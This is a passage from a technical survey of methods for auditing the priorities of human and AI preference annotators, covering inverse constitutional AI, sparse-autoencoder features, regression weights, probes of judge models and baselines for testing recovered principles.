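The recovered principles reflected the labels, since the model could not have guessed the arbitrary or reversed rules without seeing them. However, the team tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs used to generate it, so these figures don't show how well it would predict new labels.

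The principles were also worded more loosely than the original rules. One constitution for the arbitrary preferences correctly favored responses with a cat as the pet, but also favored "a humorous pet-owner interaction," which happened to appear in the examples. Five principles gave 87% agreement, compared with 75% for three, even though there were only three rules to find. The number of principles in a recovered constitution is therefore a poor guide to how many priorities the annotator has.

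AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels, provided a more realistic test. In a test on 65 pairs, GPT-4o already matched 73% of the labels without a constitution, and 68% with one. Agreement with the original labels is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right. To remove the effect of this existing agreement, the team ran the reversed-label test described in the first section. In the larger version, they inferred principles from 324 pairs and tested them on the other 324. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed labels when it had the recovered constitution, compared with 34% without it.

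The gain shows that the principles helped predict labels on new pairs, but it is less clear that they captured specific priorities. If GPT-4o had reversed its own default choices, it would have agreed with about 66% of the labels. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse its choices even where no principle applies. One of the recovered constitutions did name specific faults, such as nonsensical logic and a lack of detail, but the agreement figure doesn't measure how much each contributed.

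The principles keep some of their effect when a different model applies them. A constitution that GPT-4o had produced from the reversed labels raised Claude 3 Opus's agreement with those labels from 24% to 59%. GPT-4o reached 70% with the same constitution.

AI annotators make this kind of test harder to interpret. Language models often agree about which response is better, so an auditing model may reproduce many of an AI annotator's labels just by following its own preferences. The auditor should also measure agreement without the constitution, and credit the principles only with the improvement over that baseline. Even then, the result depends on the executor that turns the list of principles into a choice, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out.

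Different constitutions can also explain the same labels equally well. On the original AlpacaEval labels, only three of six runs produced a principle favoring wordy or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn against treating a constitution without harmful principles as evidence that the data has no harmful biases. Running the method several times and counting how often each idea recurs is more informative than relying on a single constitution.

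### Later versions of the method

Later work has mostly tried to improve the candidate principles. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) tested several changes to the ICAI algorithm and reported improvements of varying size in every setting, though datasets in which the two responses differ only subtly remained difficult. Adding the recovered constitution to a model's prompt did not clearly improve its instruction following, but the evaluation was limited. This matters little for an audit, which only needs the constitution to describe the labels.

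*Democratic ICAI* has several personas debate each comparison, then derives principles from their competing reasons. The original version generates explanations in a single pass, which can miss some of the considerations behind a complex decision. Debate could help when several attributes favor the same response, because the auditing model is less likely to pick only the most obvious one. But a wider range of plausible reasons also produces more candidate principles that could fit the labels by chance, so testing on new pairs matters more.

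The order of the steps can also change. Kostolansky, who independently came up with the name Inverse Constitutional AI in a 2024 thesis, groups the preferences first and then writes principles for each group. Findeis and colleagues doubt that more clustering would make the principles more representative, since removing duplicates had mixed effects in their experiments. The sparse autoencoder that Movva and colleagues used finds the differences between responses before anyone looks at the labels, so those differences can't be after-the-fact explanations of the choices.

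### Choosing between a fixed list and discovery

*Feedback Forensics* directly compares the two approaches on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the auditing model. The fixed list needed only one set of attribute labels for both the expert and the non-expert annotators, because those labels don't depend on anyone's preferences. It showed that both groups favored verbosity, confidence and examples, and that the non-experts favored verbosity more strongly (0.35 compared with 0.23).

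ICAI had to be run separately for each group. From the 400 candidates in each run, it kept three principles for the experts and five for the non-experts, and no principle was worded the same in both lists. For example, the experts' list favored "more detailed explanations" and the non-experts' list "a more detailed analysis." It's hard to tell from such lists whether the annotators differ or only the phrasing does. The constitutions also predicted the labels no better than GPT-4o-mini did without them. But ICAI did find level of detail, which was missing from the 40 attributes. VibeCheck, another discovery tool in the comparison, added completeness and technical complexity.

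A fixed list is therefore better for comparing annotators, tracking one annotator over time, or testing attributes mentioned in an annotator's instructions. Discovery is more useful when the labels come from an unfamiliar domain or the listed attributes predict them poorly.

Discovering principles from the data and testing a fixed list of them also work well together. In the ICAI paper, Findeis and colleagues generated and tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, then retested those that looked like possible biases on more than 13,000 pairs. One principle was to favor neutrality over providing information. In PRISM, it was relevant to 46% of the pairs and matched 58% of the labels on them, for a strength of about 0.07. In Chatbot Arena, it was relevant to 10% of the pairs and matched only 41% of their labels, so those voters tended to reject neutral responses. A person might not have thought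 to list this principle, and the discovery step alone would not have measured it reliably.

Using both is rarely too expensive. Findeis and colleagues estimated that repeating their main ICAI experiments would cost about $52 in model fees, and the new annotations for *Feedback Forensics* cost just under $150.

The larger gap is that nearly all the evidence comes from human labels. Apart from the datasets with known rules, every preference dataset in the ICAI experiments had human annotators. The only AI annotator in *Feedback Forensics* was an April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, which supplied one in five of the MultiPref labels. *Value Imprint* did not analyze any AI annotator's choices. Both methods accept AI labels without modification, but nobody in this work tested whether they recover an AI annotator's priorities when those are already known.

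An auditor with access to the annotator can run that test by giving it a few known principles, having it label a sample of pairs, and checking whether the method recovers the principles. At least one principle should go against the annotator's usual preferences, since the auditing model might otherwise guess the labels without learning anything from them. The annotator may not follow the principles perfectly, so the auditor should also check directly how often its labels obey them. If the annotator obeys a principle but the method misses it, the method could also miss a similar priority in the real labels.

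## Estimating the weight an annotator gives each attribute

A logistic regression can estimate how much of one quality an annotator would give up for another, which a list of principles leaves out. It fits a priority weight to every attribute at once, so it can separate correlated attributes such as accuracy and length. Testing attributes one at a time would credit both for many of the same choices.

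The auditor first describes each pair by its differences. For each attribute k, d_k is +1 if response A shows more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The model is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K),

where w_k is the priority weight for attribute k and b is any tendency to choose A regardless of content. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each response's score written as a weighted sum of its attributes. Software finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a small penalty on large weights.

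Suppose an annotator has a weight of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for length, and the more accurate response is also the longer one in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The annotator picks the more accurate response σ(1.5 + 0.3) = 86% of the time in those 800 pairs, and σ(1.5 − 0.3) = 77% of the time in the other 200. An auditor who looked only at length would find that the annotator picks the longer response in 73% of all pairs. The regression instead compares the log-odds of picking the more accurate response in the two groups, which are 1.8 and 1.2. Half their sum is the weight for accuracy, 1.5, and half their difference is the weight for length, 0.3. Between two equally accurate responses, this annotator would pick the longer one only 57% of the time.

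The regression needs a description of how the responses differ. An auditor can learn the differences from the text or have a model compare the responses on a list of named attributes.

### Learning the features from the text

Movva and colleagues call their method WIMHF, after the title of their paper, and it needs no list of attributes. It first uses an embedding model to turn each of the two responses into a list of 1,536 numbers. The model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. WIMHF then subtracts one list from the other. The difference captures much of what distinguishes the responses, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

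A sparse autoencoder turns these numbers into readable features. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder converts the embedding difference e into 32 feature values and sets all but the strongest to zero, which leaves about four active features per pair. The decoder then tries to rebuild e from those few values:

z = strongest values of We
ê = Vz

Training adjusts the matrices W and V to minimize the squared error ‖e − ê‖². With so few active features, the error is lowest when each one represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as bullet points in one response and plain paragraphs in the other. The sign of the feature shows which response has more of the attribute. Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the labels.

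Thirty-two features is very few compared with the tens of thousands that autoencoders can have when researchers use them to study the inside of language models. Movva and colleagues found that using 128 features produced more duplicates and did not improve predictions of the labels. But on the Community Alignment dataset it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72, so an auditor looking for narrow priorities might still want 128.

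GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis." It does this five times with different examples. To test each description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs and picks the response in each that fits the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these picks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Only 4.9 passed when principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data with fewer numbers, replaced the autoencoder.

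This test is lenient, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was only 0.33. A description is therefore only a rough guide to what its feature measures, which is another reason to read the pairs behind it.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the value of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ means that β_j measures the effect of the feature between responses of similar length. To make the result easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert it into the change in a response's predicted win rate when that response has the feature and the other lacks it.

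Each regression contains only one feature and length, so the effects of features that tend to occur together still overlap. An auditor can separate them by putting all the features into one regression. Controlling for length is optional. Features that resemble length appear among the strongest preferences without this control, but adding it may make a real preference for detail look weaker, because detailed responses are usually longer. Running the regression both ways shows how much of each effect depends on length.

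### How much the learned features explain

Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model they trained on the same labels. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which the annotator preferred response A than to one in which the annotator preferred response B. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Across five datasets with human labels, the 32 features together averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. The features, which a person can inspect, therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

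Results differ widely across the datasets behind this average. On Chatbot Arena, the features did almost as well as the reward model (0.700 compared with 0.716). On HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, they reached only 0.587 compared with 0.789. Most of that loss occurred before the autoencoder, since a regression on the full embedding difference reached only 0.647. Embeddings of the responses may not capture whether a response suits its prompt, and adding information about how the prompt and response relate raised the score to 0.674. An auditor who finds a gap like this should report that the weights leave out much of what decided the labels.

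Another test used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which were not part of WIMHF's input. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of them mentioned something related to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The difference is good evidence that the features capture things people notice. It is weaker evidence that the weights have the right sign, because an explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the same topic, even if the annotator's opinion was the opposite of what the weight implied. People also often misjudge the reasons for their own choices.

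WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI, the previous section's method in which a model proposes principles, tend to identify different preferences. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues tested how well each method's top ten features or principles predicted the labels when fitted together with response length. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Using WIMHF, they found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, which lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In many of the pairs behind this result, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied. None of the proposed principles captured the dislike of refusals. The principles were usually broader, such as answering the question with specifics. When both sets were fitted together, 34 features and 21 principles remained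 significant, so an auditor can learn something from each method.

Annotators in the same dataset can also have different weights. To measure this, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator their own weight for a feature and assumed these weights were normally distributed with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. In Community Alignment, the weight for plain paragraphs over lists had a mean of −0.37, so the average annotator preferred lists, but its standard deviation of 0.42 implies that about 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Preferences can also conflict between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. If an auditor fits one weight to a mixture of such labels, opposite preferences can cancel out and look like indifference. Where the dataset records which AI annotator produced each label, the auditor should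 fit each annotator separately.

### Weights fitted to GPT-4o's labels

One of the seven datasets in the WIMHF paper, the preference mixture for the Tulu 3 family of open models, has AI labels. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Tulu 3's developers collected many models' responses to about 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

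Movva and colleagues kept 19 features for this dataset, and 15 of them significantly predicted the labels. The table shows some of the largest effects and one relevant to safety. All are adjusted for length.

| Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |
| Direct answer with relevant content | +41 | 7% |
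| Structured, instructional response | +27 | 23% |
| Fulfills a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| Statements about being an AI | −20 | 10% |
| Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

Nearly any annotator would prefer a fluent answer to an incoherent one, so the top two rows mainly show that the dataset contains some very poor responses. The preferences for structure and against statements about being an AI are more distinctive of GPT-4o. The result for requests that violate content guidelines could matter for safety, but an auditor would need to read the pairs to tell whether GPT-4o favored harmful answers or marked down unnecessary refusals of requests that only looked harmful.

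The last row also shows the limits of controlling for length. Short, minimal responses did much worse even after the adjustment. They may have lacked useful content, but the result could also come from the regression's assumption that each additional word has the same effect on the log-odds. If GPT-4o penalized very short answers heavily and was indifferent between medium and long ones, the regression would attribute part of the length effect to this feature.

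These weights describe how GPT-4o scored responses, and it might have chosen differently if it had compared them side by side. They also don't cover the mathematics and coding questions that Movva and colleagues removed.

### Asking annotators about named attributes

Learned features don't show how the annotator itself judged the responses. An annotator that chooses an inaccurate answer may give little weight to accuracy, or it may have misjudged which answer was more accurate. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They gave 21 AI annotators 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and asked each annotator for its overall choice. In separate prompts, they asked which response showed more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, warmth or factual accuracy. They asked every attribute question with the responses in both orders and discarded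 answers that changed with the order. This took 182.7 million model calls.

The annotators often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. Cao and colleagues left two small models out of the main comparison because the models chose the second response about 80% of the time. Among the other 19, when two annotators picked different winners, they gave the same answer on 85.9% of the attribute questions that both had answered consistently, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. For one pair of responses about home workouts, eight annotators preferred response A and 11 preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently about insightfulness all found A more insightful.

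Discarding inconsistent answers accounts for part of this agreement. When two annotators picked different winners, both had a consistent answer to only 22% of the attribute questions. With answers from just one order, they agreed about attributes 69.5% of the time. Across all pairs, one-order answers agreed about as often as the annotators agreed about the winner (76.5% compared with 76.7%). The annotators therefore mostly agree about clear differences but often disagree about whether an attribute differs. People had the same difficulty when they judged the relevance of politeness and confidence for *Feedback Forensics*.

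Agreement also varied widely by attribute. These figures cover all 21 annotators:

| Attribute | Agreement when they pick the same winner | Agreement when they pick different winners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

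Two annotators agree about verbosity roughly as often when they pick different winners as when they pick the same one, but they agree about accuracy much less often when they pick different winners. They may pick different winners because they disagree about the facts, or an annotator may form an overall preference first and then rate the response it likes as more accurate. In the second case, the regression would give accuracy too much weight, because the accuracy judgment would already reflect the preference it is supposed to explain. An auditor can test for this by improving the formatting of one response without changing its facts. If the annotator then rates that response as more accurate, its other preferences are affecting its accuracy judgments.

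### How weights differ between annotators

Two annotators can agree on how much of each attribute a response has and still choose differently because they weigh the attributes differently. Suppose response A is more specific and response B is more insightful, with no other differences. An annotator with a weight of 1.2 for specificity and 0.5 for insight prefers A with probability σ(1.2 − 0.5) = 67%. A second annotator, with weights of 0.4 and 1.1, prefers A with probability σ(0.4 − 1.1) = 33%. But if A were both more specific and more insightful, the two annotators would prefer it 85% and 82% of the time, so telling them apart would take a very large number of such pairs.

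Cao and colleagues looked for cases like this by selecting pairs in which two annotators had both answered at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them. The annotators still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Different priorities are only one possible reason for the 14.5%. They collected each overall choice in a single order, so position bias and random variation probably caused some of these disagreements. Requiring at least 40 shared attributes lowered the rate from 14.5% to 7.5%, but also changed which pairs were included.

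The fitted weights give stronger evidence that priorities differ. For each annotator, Cao and colleagues fitted a regression from its attribute judgments to its overall choices. The regressions predicted choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 82.2%. To check whether the weights were stable, they fitted them separately on two halves of the data and calculated the correlation r between the results. The reliability of weights fitted on the full data is approximately 2r / (1 + r), which ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different annotators' weights was only 0.609. A simulation in which every annotator had the same true weights gave 0.944, so noise in the estimates explains little of the difference between annotators.

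Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The two Gemma models differ, so an audit of one version of an annotator may not apply to the next.

For these comparisons, Cao and colleagues used the same attribute judgments for every annotator, taken from the majority view of the 19 models. The annotators' weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575, and predicted choices almost as well as before (82.0%). An auditor who can no longer query an annotator could therefore use other models' attribute judgments, but would need to refit the weights. When the researchers kept an annotator's original weights but replaced its attribute judgments with another model's, prediction accuracy fell to 73.9%. Weights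 fitted using other models' judgments also mix the annotator's priorities with its mistakes. If it often misjudges accuracy, its fitted weight for accuracy will be lower than the weight it actually gives that attribute.

Reliable weights for 87 attributes require a lot of data. When Cao and colleagues fitted each source separately, the weights were much less stable. The split-half figure was 0.41 for the 2,500 pairs from UltraFeedback and 0.19 for the 807 pairs from IF-RewardBench, and it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78 even for sources with 4,000 pairs. An auditor with a few thousand labels should therefore use a shorter list of attributes and repeat the split-half check. A shorter list also requires fewer calls. Comparing 5,000 pairs on 20 attributes in both orders takes 200,000 calls, while the full study needed about 8.7 million per annotator.

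### Reading the weights correctly

When attributes overlap, the fitted model can split the weight between them. Suppose detail and depth always favor the same response, and their combined effect is 1.2. Weights of 1.2 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0.6 and 0.6. Cao and colleagues used a common penalty, the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weight is split evenly. Each attribute then looks half as important as the quality they share. In *JudgeProfile*, depth had the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes, ignoring sign. But the list also included explanatory depth, detail level, elaboration and completeness, so this doesn't show that the annotators were indifferent to depth. An auditor should merge near-duplicates before fitting, or report the combined weight of each group.

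Random choices shrink every weight, just as they shrink strength. In the fit with shared attribute judgments, the largest positive weight was 0.52 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.21 for the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. The regression also predicted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's choices less well (71% compared with 84%), so that model's low weights may reflect inconsistency rather than weaker priorities. To compare the relative importance of attributes across annotators, Cao and colleagues divided each weight by the average size of that annotator's weights.

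An attribute can have a large weight but decide few labels. Harmfulness had the largest average weight in the study, in the negative direction, but the 19 annotators gave a consistent answer about it on only 13% of pairs. As with kappa, the auditor should report each attribute's weight together with how often the attribute differs.

The regression also assumes that an attribute matters equally in every conversation. A sensible annotator would value empathy more in a reply to a message about grief than in an answer to a question about spreadsheets, but a single weight averages over both. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may combine attributes in more complicated ways. Fitting separate weights for different kinds of prompts can reveal some of this variation if there are enough pairs of each kind.

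Even a stable weight is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing the attribute would change the annotator's choice. An auditor who can still query the annotator can test this more directly by editing one attribute and having the annotator label the pair again.

### Evidence from inside the model

A priority weight describes behavior, so it can't show whether an annotator missed a quality or detected it and chose for other reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, investigated this with models whose parameters are public, so they could read and edit the internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

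One of their tests used LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is worse. Across 50 AI annotators, the choices matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both answer orders. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from the annotator's activations. The probe was right 84.6% of the time. Some of this came from length, since always picking the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels.

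The annotators' activations therefore contained information about the better answer that their choices did not reflect. If an audit finds that an annotator gives correctness little weight in pairs like these, the annotator may still be able to recognize the correct answer. Across eight benchmarks, the probe improved on the annotators' choices by an average of about 12 percentage points, but by only one or two points on HH-RLHF and JudgeBench. The gains were largest where length alone predicted the human labels well.

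A probe learns from human labels which information to look for, so it doesn't reveal the annotator's priorities. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that the information is present in the activations, that changing the activations changes the choice, and that the annotator used the information to choose. They support the first claim with probes and the second with experiments on 41 annotators, and they leave the third open.

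In those experiments, the researchers replaced activations partway through the network with activations from a different input. This typically began to change the final choice a little over halfway through the layers. They also switched off a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, which reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing the direction in the activations that represents length changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This is causal evidence, which a regression on labels can't provide, that the internal representation of length affects the choice. But removing this direction did not make the annotators agree more often with people, so reducing a bias doesn't necessarily improve the labels.

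Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for finding such components, estimates how much each one contributes directly to the output. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects that researchers measured by disabling the components. Most of the biased effect reached the output indirectly, through later parts of the network, so the shortcut missed it. An auditor who wants to explain a weight by pointing to a component should therefore disable that component and measure whether the choices change. Outside auditors can't access the activations of closed models such as GPT-4o, so for those annotators they can only change the inputs.

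## Checking that the recovered principles explain the labels

Recovered principles can predict an annotator's labels without explaining them, because a list of principles doesn't determine a choice by itself. Suppose an auditing model recovers the three principles from the first section's health example: accuracy, referral and reassurance. In a new pair, response A is more accurate, while response B refers the user to a doctor and is more reassuring. B does better on two of the three principles, so it wins if they count equally, but A wins if accuracy always comes first. A language model given the same list could choose either, depending on its existing preferences.

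Clifford and colleagues use the term "executor" for the procedure that turns principles into a choice. They argue that accuracy depends on both the constitution and the executor, so an auditor who reports it has to find out how much each contributed. They measure a single principle as *Feedback Forensics* does, by its coverage (which that toolkit calls relevance) and its accuracy on the pairs it covers.

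Reconstruction accuracy for a whole constitution is the share of held-out labels that an executor predicts correctly. Agreement between executors is the share of pairs on which two executors given the same principles choose the same response. Two executors that each predict 65% of the labels correctly could agree on every pair or on as few as 30%.

### The same principles with different executors

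Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) on three datasets of human preferences: PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. They used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, giving 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they built a constitution of 30 principles, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training labels.

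Five executors then predicted the held-out labels. One was a language model that read the constitution and both responses. The other four used only the principles' votes on each pair. Majority vote picks the response with more votes, and priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate in training. A decision tree checks the principles' votes one after another, and the last executor combines many such trees. The table also includes ICAI+, a refined version of the method.

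| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with language model, ICAI | Agreement with language model, ICAI+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original ICAI principles, the language model and the majority vote chose different responses on 26.6% of pairs. Given their accuracies, the model must have predicted the label correctly on about 57% of those pairs and the majority vote on the other 43%, so each predicted many labels that the other missed.

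The language model is less constrained than a vote count. It can ignore a vague principle, decide which of two conflicting principles matters more, or apply a criterion that isn't on the list. The prompt in this study allowed all three by having the model judge which response was "better overall" based on the principles. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from its own preferences.

A single tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues give a mathematical reason. A tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of d principles (with d odd). A path through the tree can end in A only after at least (d+1)/2 principles have favored A, because otherwise the unchecked principles could still change the result. That leaves at most (d−1)/2 principles unchecked, so each endpoint for A covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the 2^(d−1) combinations of votes in which A wins.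 With 29 principles, the tree would need at least 16,384 endpoints, too many for anyone to read. The regression in the previous section is also a transparent executor, and it needs only one weight per principle.

### When another model applies the principles

Changing the auditing model can change the votes that an executor combines. Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them to the held-out pairs. Two different models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for repeated runs of one model. When both runs found that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time if the models were different and 80.5% of the time if the model was the same.

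Part of the disagreement is therefore noise, and part comes from differences in how models interpret the text. The weakest models account for much of the difference in interpretation. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes, nearly as often as a typical model agreed with itself, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on only 65.4%. These pairwise figures are uncertain because they come from only three datasets.

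Short attribute names may leave less to interpretation than full principles. Cao and colleagues found 84.3% agreement about named attributes on a set of contested pairs where 21 annotators agreed about the winner only 49.8% of the time. They counted only answers that stayed the same when the responses were swapped, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

A second auditing model is most useful on unclear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judging setups averaged 96.5% accuracy when classifying answers in one benchmark. But on ambiguous items, two setups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. An auditor with a limited budget could run the second model only on pairs where the principles' votes are close.

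Different models can also find different principles in the same labels. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat produced a constitution about expressing understanding of the user's concern, the context of relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's constitution favored inviting the user to elaborate, practical cash-flow advice and regular maintenance. Using their own constitutions, DeepSeek correctly predicted 65.7% of the held-out labels and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the accuracies were close, so it doesn't show how often different constitutions predict labels about equally well.

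### How ICAI+ refines the principles

ICAI+ changes only how the auditing model produces candidate principles. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and drops weak ones early. In most runs, a candidate had to apply to at least 2% of the pairs after the first 50, and to match at least 55% of the labels once it had applied to more than four pairs. If it matched between 55% and 65%, the auditing model read examples of the principle's successes and failures, rewrote it to correct the failures, and put the new version through the same tests.

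The early test saves money but can discard principles that reflect real priorities. A principle that matches 65% of labels overall has about a 24% chance of matching two or fewer of the first five it is tested on, in which case ICAI+ drops it.

Refinement improved the accuracy of the majority vote much more than that of the language model, narrowing the gap between them from 3.8 percentage points to 0.9. After refinement, an auditor can therefore use the majority vote, whose every step is visible, and lose little accuracy. Rewriting contributed to the improvement, since rewritten principles predicted labels better than principles that had only been filtered.

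ICAI+ did not make different models apply the principles much more consistently. The models agreed on which response a principle favored 73.0% of the time, up from 72.2%, but their agreement on whether it applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favors specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format," and two models may disagree about whether a prompt requests either. The language model and the majority vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

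Accurate rules can also be hard for people to use. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that summarizes an AI annotator's decisions about harmful content as a set of rules. The rules closely matched the annotator's decisions, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them. Participants found the explanations significantly more useful than a baseline method's, even though their understanding improved only marginally. Because readers' opinions of the constitution are a poor test of whether they understand it, an auditor should ask them to predict some labels from it.

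### Finding out what the constitution adds

Accuracy can be much lower on held-out labels than on training labels. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, the majority vote predicted 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of new ones. One AlpacaEval constitution shows why. Its median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and matched the label every time. On held-out pairs, the principles' average accuracy fell from 88% to 59%.

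Testing on held-out labels doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the executor itself, so the auditor also needs to run the executor without a constitution. Suppose it predicts 700 of 1,000 labels correctly without one and 720 with one. Random guessing would get about 500, so the executor alone accounts for 200 of the 220 correct predictions above chance, and the constitution adds only 20. Reporting only the 72% accuracy would wrongly suggest that the principles explain most of the annotator's choices.

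The auditor can learn more by comparing the two runs pair by pair. Suppose the constitution changes the executor's choice on 100 pairs, correcting 60 errors and introducing 40. The other 660 correct predictions are the same with or without the constitution. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about zero to four points, so there may be no real gain. If the gain holds up on more data, the auditor can read the changed pairs to see which principles made a difference.

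The gain should also be compared with the largest gain possible. If noise limits even a perfect description of the annotator's priorities to 86%, as with the models that Yagubyan tested, the constitution has gained 2 of the 16 points available above the executor's baseline.

Even correct principles may produce only a small gain. If the annotator and the executor both favor accurate answers, a correct principle about accuracy will change few predictions. A transparent executor, such as a majority vote on the same principles, helps show how much the principles contribute. If the vote predicts 69% of the labels, the principles carry most of the information, but if it predicts 53%, most of the language model's success probably comes from its own preferences. The auditing model's preferences can still influence the individual votes, so it is worth repeating them with a second model. Clifford and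 colleagues did not include a baseline without a constitution, so their 64.5% can't be divided between the principles and the model's own preferences.

An unrelated constitution is another useful baseline, since any list of criteria might change how the executor reads the responses. *C3AI* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on 50 examples written for ten principles. The model picked the intended response 90.0% of the time when given the matching principle and still did so 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different question, mostly because the principles were broad enough to apply to other questions.

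A better control is to shuffle the training labels and run the whole discovery method again. The resulting constitution will have a similar length and style but contain no information about the annotator. If it raises the executor's accuracy from 70% to 71.5%, the real principles account for only half a point of the gain in the example. The ICAI experiments by Findeis and colleagues included a different control, an annotator that reverses all its default choices. That control is useful when the labels conflict with the executor's usual preferences.

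The auditor should also test how well superficial features alone predict the labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given both responses, the predictors reproduced between 54.7% and 67.4% of the labels in four public datasets. If a constitution about honesty and helpfulness does no better than such a predictor on the same pairs, its accuracy is weak evidence that the annotator values either.

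### Planted rules and edited responses

The auditor can test the whole method on labels that follow a known, planted rule. A simple program can relabel the real pairs, for example by choosing the response that doesn't refuse the request, or the shorter one when both or neither refuse. The auditor then runs the same discovery method and executor on the new labels. To make the test realistic, the program should also flip labels at random at a rate that matches the annotator's noise.

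The planted rule should combine principles that sometimes conflict. ICAI recovered simple planted rules, but Findeis and colleagues built each of those pairs around a single rule, so the test showed little about how the method combines rules. In the refusal example, the method might correctly list both refusals and length but miss that refusals take priority. A majority vote would then tie whenever the shorter response refuses. Testing those pairs separately would expose the error, even if overall accuracy were high.

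The editing test for attributes also works for principles. The auditor should include some irrelevant edits, which should leave the annotator's choice unchanged. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven models that graded scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording. Others made a claim broader or more certain than its evidence allowed, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict.

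The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. They detected the removal of a hedge, such as "may," 21% of the time. An annotator with this weakness might prefer carefully worded responses in ordinary pairs because those responses are also better in other ways. A recovered principle about careful wording would then predict the annotator's labels on those pairs but fail when an edit changed only the wording.

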